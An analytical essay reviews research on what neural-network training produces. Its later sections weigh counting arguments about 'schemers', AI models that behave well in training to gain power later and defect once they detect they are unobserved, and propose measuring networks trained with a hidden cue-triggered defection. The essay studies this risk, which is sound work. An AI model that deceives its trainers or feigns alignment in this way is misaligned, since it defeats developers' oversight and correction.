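In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recovered models of the environment from the Q-values of networks trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from the networks' choices. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. It should equal the average, over the possible next states, of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing. If the reward function is known, each goal therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown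 transition probabilities, and enough different goals leave only one solution. In a small world of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

Letcher and colleagues also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four positions. They trained new policies entirely inside this model, and those policies were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, which the original agent had never been trained to do. Across agents, performance had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the extracted model. Part of this correlation is expected, because accurate Q-values tend to produce both good choices and accurate solutions to the equations. The success with target speeds is stronger evidence that the network held information beyond what its own goals required,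 though a separate algorithm had to extract that information and plan with it.

### Bets, predictions and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* requires good performance only on average, and also covers agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a particular kind of observation. If this has probability p, the best bet wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The regret δ is the fraction by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of this. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then

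δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m), where m = |p − 1/2|.

For p = 0.9, an agent with a regret of 0.05 bets wrongly less than 6% of the time. For p = 0.51, even an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret below 0.05. An agent with low average regret must therefore predict well wherever the outcome is fairly certain, provided that the tests include enough such cases.

Simple bets do not show how certain the agent is, since the best bet is the same whether the event's probability p is 0.6 or 0.9. To measure its certainty, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with K evenly spaced chances. The share of lotteries the agent turns down estimates p, with a mean squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root mean squared error is at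 most 0.15.

The theorem about memory concerns situations that look alike but have different histories. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows, with 90% reliability, which of two doors at the far end will open, and the far end looks the same either way. If an agent's memory is in the same state whatever the light showed, it must bet with the same probabilities in both cases, and its average regret is 0.44 however it bets. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about what the light showed.

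This proof uses no facts about training either, and its conclusion is similarly limited, because an agent that stored a raw recording of its whole history would satisfy it. If the tests fall into separate groups, the theorem implies that memory has to preserve the distinctions each group needs. The paper calls this informational modularity. It is weaker than the modularity Wentworth wants, because a single memory with no separate parts could hold all the distinctions.

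### Two loops in an automaton

The automata theorem is about the policy's internal mechanism. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between states according to fixed rules. The input encodes the goal, the starting state and the history so far, and the state the machine ends in determines the action.

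The agent faces a series of growing environments, each containing the one before. Its performance in an environment is its probability of success summed over all combinations of starting state and goal, and a policy is more robust than another if its performance grows at a faster rate. A lookup table has finitely many entries and takes some default action everywhere else. The entries involve only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal, so there is a constant C such that in every environment

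performance of the table ≤ C + performance of always taking the default action.

A policy that is more robust than every constant policy must therefore give each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, so it can't be a lookup table. An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so each of the two actions must have a loop that leads to it. According to the post, the automaton must then contain at least two distinct loops.

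The theorem guarantees very little structure. Every finite automaton has at least one loop, because it must revisit a state on any input longer than its number of states, so the theorem only raises the minimum from one to two. A machine that outputs "left" if the last symbol is 0 and "right" if it is 1 already has two loops, and it has no model, search or goal. Even the minimum of two depends on how loops are counted. An automaton that switches between two states at every symbol, with a different action for each state, has a single loop, which counts as two only if it is counted once for each action. The post acknowledges that this is a long way from an agent.

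The robustness condition can also fail in cases where one would want to apply it. If always going left succeeds for even 1% of all combinations of starting state and goal, this policy's performance grows at the fastest possible rate, so no other policy can be more robust. However, the inequality supports the slightly stronger result that a policy can't be a lookup table if its lead over every constant policy grows without limit, even if their performance grows at the same rate.

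### A gridworld agent that learns in stages

These theorems describe agents that have already passed a test. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* instead asks which agents a learner tends to find as its experience grows. It extends singular learning theory by replacing the loss with regret G, here the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible. After n episodes, a region's free energy is then about nG + λ ln n, so a simpler policy, with a lower local learning coefficient λ, can be favoured at first despite its higher regret. It loses its advantage when

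n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

The proof assumes that no episode's reward can exceed the best expected reward from the same start, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can express an optimal policy. For suboptimal policies, such as those of the early stages, the result needs a further condition that must be checked in each case.

In the experiment, a network controlled a mouse in an empty 11-by-11 grid and earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The researchers trained 25 networks with a standard policy-gradient method, a form of SGD that makes rewarded actions more likely, and estimated λ during each stage.

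| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply while λ rose, as the theory predicts. For example, if the first two stages differed in regret by 0.01, the formula would put the switch between them at about 114,000 episodes. With other settings, some or all runs went straight from the first stage to the third.

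The theorem is about the posterior, but the experiment used SGD, and the researchers describe the precise relation between the two as an open question. The results fit the sampling account but support it only moderately, because gradient descent is known to learn simple patterns first for reasons that do not depend on sampling. A higher λ also does not show that the agent has begun to plan, because in an empty square, comparing the positions of the mouse and the cheese is enough to find a shortest path.

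During the third stage, the estimates of λ gradually fell, although the policy hardly changed. The network seems to have moved towards a simpler internal way of computing the same behaviour, which a posterior over weights would favour. Such a shift could not be detected from any record of the agent's actions.

### Does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as red crosses and blue diamonds in small mazes. Some agents had one goal and others had two in sequence. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the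 pairs left out of the fit, ignoring near-ties.

Goals from the first stage still influenced behaviour after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. In that case, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

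Their model, latent policy gradients, reproduces this pattern with ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape. An object's value depends on the numbers for its features, and simulated training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all ten numbers start at zero, each step raises the goal's two numbers equally, and training stops when those two add up to 1.

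| Order of training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the cross gains less value. The agent ends up preferring diamonds to crosses, although it trained on crosses more recently. If the objects were a red diamond and a blue cross, every feature would end at 0.5 in either order.

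The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. They allow features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. Brown and Young compared this model with versions that ignored the order of the stages or used only the last stage. The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
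|---|---|---|
| Stages in their actual order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that ignores order achieves 99% of the full model's improvement over equal probabilities when fitted to all the agents, and 91% in the harder test. These averages understate the effect of order where it exists. For example, half of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze had goals with no feature in common. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order.

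A sampler that ignores the path of training cannot produce such effects of task order. If guess-and-check draws random weights until it finds some that do well on both tasks, the posterior is the same in either order, because the tasks and the distribution of random weights are the same. Any systematic difference between the two orders must come from something else. A sampler conditioned only on the second task would explain the effects even less well, because the first task would have no influence on the result. The sampling claim concerns only where training ends, so it is less of a problem that agents pass through different stages, as in the gridworld.

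The results are compatible with a weaker claim, that each stage samples from the good weights near its starting point. The first stage would then supply the prior for the second, and reversing the stages would change that prior. The earlier comparisons of SGD with random sampling would still hold, since they used single runs from random weights, but the path taken in training would matter. Brown and Young note that developers usually train the most advanced AI systems in several stages. In such a system, a structure learned early might survive even if it occupied only a tiny share of the weights that do well on the later tasks. An argument from that share alone would then wrongly predict that the structure is absent.

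## Do arguments that count possible goals follow from the account?

Some people debating which goals training gives to capable AI systems use a looser version of the argument about shares of weight space. They argue that many different goals would give such a system strategic reasons to behave well in training, and very few of these are the goal its developers intended, so training probably produces a system that behaves well for strategic reasons. The sampling account does not imply this conclusion, but it does show what one would have to measure to test it.

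### Schemers, saints and gold coins

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it understands the process that trains it and aims for high reward in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He compares schemers with other models that would also score well. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training puts pressure on results. A "training saint" wants gold coins in the episode. Another model might want something that nearly always comes with the coins, and another might want the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer can want almost anything beyond the episode, as long as power would help and behaving well now is a way to gain that power.

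So there are more possible schemers than possible non-schemers. Carlsmith calls it the strict counting argument to conclude directly from this that SGD will probably produce a schemer. He doesn't accept the argument, because it treats SGD as equally likely to produce each individual model. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, for example, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial probability, because there are many ways to end up with it and no strong reason to rule it out. Drawing on other arguments as well, he estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

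### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody in which SGD should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen uniformly from all those that fit the 992 problems would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet the trained network generalised.

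The parody has the same form as the strict argument but a false conclusion, so the form is invalid. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody can't support so low a figure. It shows that treating all functions as equally likely is a mistake, and the sampling account explains that this is because random weights make some functions far more probable than others. Neither point shows which goals are more probable under the real distribution. Good results on new examples of the training task aren't evidence against scheming either, because a schemer would also do well on them.

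Belrose and Pope also give reasons that concern the real distribution. Scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into the shallow networks that, on one view, make up a deep one. It also requires the system to change its behaviour suddenly when subtle signs show that it is no longer being tested, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. These reasons are relevant but so far weak. Much of the evidence for this tendency comes from small networks and image classifiers, and a language model already has to reverse its answer when the word "not" is added to a question.

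### Counting weights instead of goals

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger, who had earlier argued for expecting schemers, replied that the argument should count settings of the weights. Since many settings compute each simple function, networks that generalise can outnumber those that overfit, and the parody no longer works. The argument about schemers then depends on how much of the volume of possible weight settings produces schemers.

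The two ways of counting can give opposite answers. Suppose a network's weights take up 100 bits and all settings are equally likely. There are 1,024 goals that would make the network a schemer and one intended goal, and every network with any of these goals passes training. Each schemer needs 60 bits to have particular values, so its probability is 2^(−60), and the schemers together have

2^10 × 2^(−60) = 2^(−50).

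The table shows how the odds depend on the number of bits that the intended goal needs.

| Bits needed for the intended goal | Odds by number of goals | Odds by volume |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer | 1,024 to 1 for the intended goal |
| 50 | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer | even |
| 60 | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer |

The two methods agree only in the last row, where every individual goal has the same volume. Carlsmith objected to the strict argument's use of that assumption.

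Counting by volume therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of the intended goal. Steven Byrnes, in a later comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope, argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing fills the gap, the goal is whatever random bits happen to be there. Suppose that aiming a network at the intended goal takes k bits, that scheming takes s extra bits of machinery, and that any goal at all will do for a schemer. The odds in favour of a schemer are then

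2^(k − s) to 1.

In Byrnes's argument s is small, because he is considering systems that can already plan and deceive. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast algorithms, but he thinks this evidence might be very weak. The formula also assumes that the network stores its goal separately from the rest of its workings. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that people may then describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, there is no fixed list of goals to count, though one could still ask what share of possible weight settings leads to the dangerous behaviour.

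### When is fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith separates two ways in which simplicity could affect what training produces. A simpler goal might raise the network's reward by freeing some of its parameters for other tasks. Or SGD might favour simpler models even when the reward is the same. Carlsmith cites Mingard's work on the simplicity bias of random weights as possible evidence for the second. He finds the theoretical bound behind that work close to trivial, because under any distribution the probable outcomes can be given short descriptions, but he thinks the measurements are more substantive.

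Carlsmith then estimates how much simplicity a schemer could gain. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Pointing to a typical one takes at most about 50 bits, so a schemer with the easiest possible goal saves about 50 parameters, one for each bit. He concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

That is right if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters. But in the sampling account, the prior depends on the number of bits, not on the fraction of the network they occupy, so a model that needs 50 fewer bits is 2^50, or about 10^15, times more probable under the prior. The same arithmetic can also count against schemers. If a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits but working out when to cooperate and when to defect takes 60 extra, the schemer is about a thousand times less probable than the intended model. Carlsmith mentions that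 such reasoning may need extra parameters, but nobody knows how many.

The effect of a difference in performance, by contrast, grows with the amount of data. In the posterior that weights each network by its loss, if a schemer's average loss is 0.001 higher, about 35,000 examples cancel a factor of 2^50 in its favour in the prior. Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example in which schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of possible goals, overcoming those odds takes only 100 steps. Both calculations assume that something about schemers makes training disfavour them. If schemers and non-schemers do equally well on every example, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

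A prior over goals would also predict which goal a schemer has. Carlsmith points out that if SGD selects strongly for simple goals and the course of training doesn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the simplest long-term goal, even if that is maximising hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the course of training.

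### Tests that a schemer passes

A recent exchange in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay concerns an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent was trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. One commenter took the result as evidence against counting arguments, because astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the altered training data, but the agent learned the intended one, presumably because the others were more complicated. Another replied that, under any reasonable version of a network's prior, the bad generalisations still vastly outweigh the good ones.

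The experiment can't distinguish between them. "Go right" fails whenever the coin is elsewhere, so a few altered levels are enough to eliminate it. A schemer that understands its training would collect the coin in every altered level, so these levels wouldn't eliminate it, just as extra tests didn't eliminate an always-successful heuristic in the argument about agent structure. Byrnes makes this point, but adds that the agents in that game are far from capable of such scheming, and he isn't sure it is a good way to think about current language models either. He agrees that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out strategic deception.

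### Random according to which distribution?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares arguments that count possible goals with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

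Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. They mention but don't accept a restricted version by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which applies only to the variables that explain the others. This version fits the sampling account well, because a network's weights determine its behaviour and any goals it has. The starting distribution of those weights in a training run is known, so there is no need to assume indifference even about the weights.

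A commenter on the 2026 post proposed something close to this, considering every possible setting of an enormous transformer's weights. Some fraction of the resulting networks would be superintelligent, and the commenter thought that only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author called this a more reasonable starting point, but replied that one could say the same about legs. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it gives less the further the count is from how training works.

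The reply seems right, and the sampling account adds a reason. A small share of the prior doesn't by itself stop training from finding a function. Only a tiny fraction of all functions classify handwritten digits well, yet training finds them. The relevant comparison is between friendly and unfriendly systems that pass the same training, and the commenter described their figures as only illustrative.

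### Wolves with rifles

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects more broadly to arguments that predict a trained system's goals from what training selects for. If developers reward a system for human approval, a system that wants approval earns the same reward today as one that wants approval until next year and something else afterwards. Calling the second goal more complicated is already a claim about how networks learn and represent goals. Turner compares such arguments to a gunsmith's prediction that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because rifles would give them a great advantage. The gunsmith understands natural selection but not biology, and so overlooks that no series of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle.

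A more realistic example is reinforcement learning. Suppose a game has a glitch that gives a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions. Training changes a system only in response to actions it has tried, so the system will almost certainly never learn to use the glitch. If guess-and-check kept only networks with the highest possible score, every network it returned would use the glitch. So when a system's behaviour determines what data it receives, it is less clear which posterior training is supposed to sample from.

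Turner thinks a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He thinks the evidence from Mingard and colleagues supports counting weights, so he mainly objects that nobody has made this estimate.

Carlsmith takes the same results as weak evidence that SGD's need to build a model step by step makes little difference to the outcome. He guesses that it does matter, as it seems to in evolution, which has trouble producing wheels. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Carlsmith objects to combining different kinds of sensitivity. Two runs that generalise differently because they began from different random weights are consistent with the sampling account, since two random draws may also differ.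 A solution that SGD reaches much less often than its volume suggests would contradict the account.

Rejecting the sampling account is not by itself a reason to think scheming less likely. Carlsmith thinks comparing finished models favours non-schemers, because schemers have to do extra reasoning. In his view, the most likely way to get a schemer is for SGD to reach a suitable goal early in training and then get stuck there.

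### What would have to be measured

Making the counting argument exact would require a criterion for which weight settings count as schemers, an estimate of their total volume among the settings that pass training, and the same estimate for settings that produce the intended goal. None of these exists for a realistic network.

Researchers could start by estimating local volumes. They could train two networks to behave alike in training, give one a hidden tendency to defect when a particular cue appears, and compare the volumes around them. Similar comparisons have found smaller volumes around networks trained on extra mislabelled examples. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extra examples equal to only about 3% of the original training set were enough to show the difference, except in some runs on CIFAR-10.

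However, a smaller volume around one schemer would not refute the counting argument, because a local estimate leaves out schemers with other goals.

Even an accurate total would predict the result of training only if the optimiser tended to find functions in proportion to their volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly offset the unevenness of the map from weights to functions, and so reduce some of the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. If they are right, a count by volume would be less reliable for networks trained with Adam, which is a common choice for large language models.
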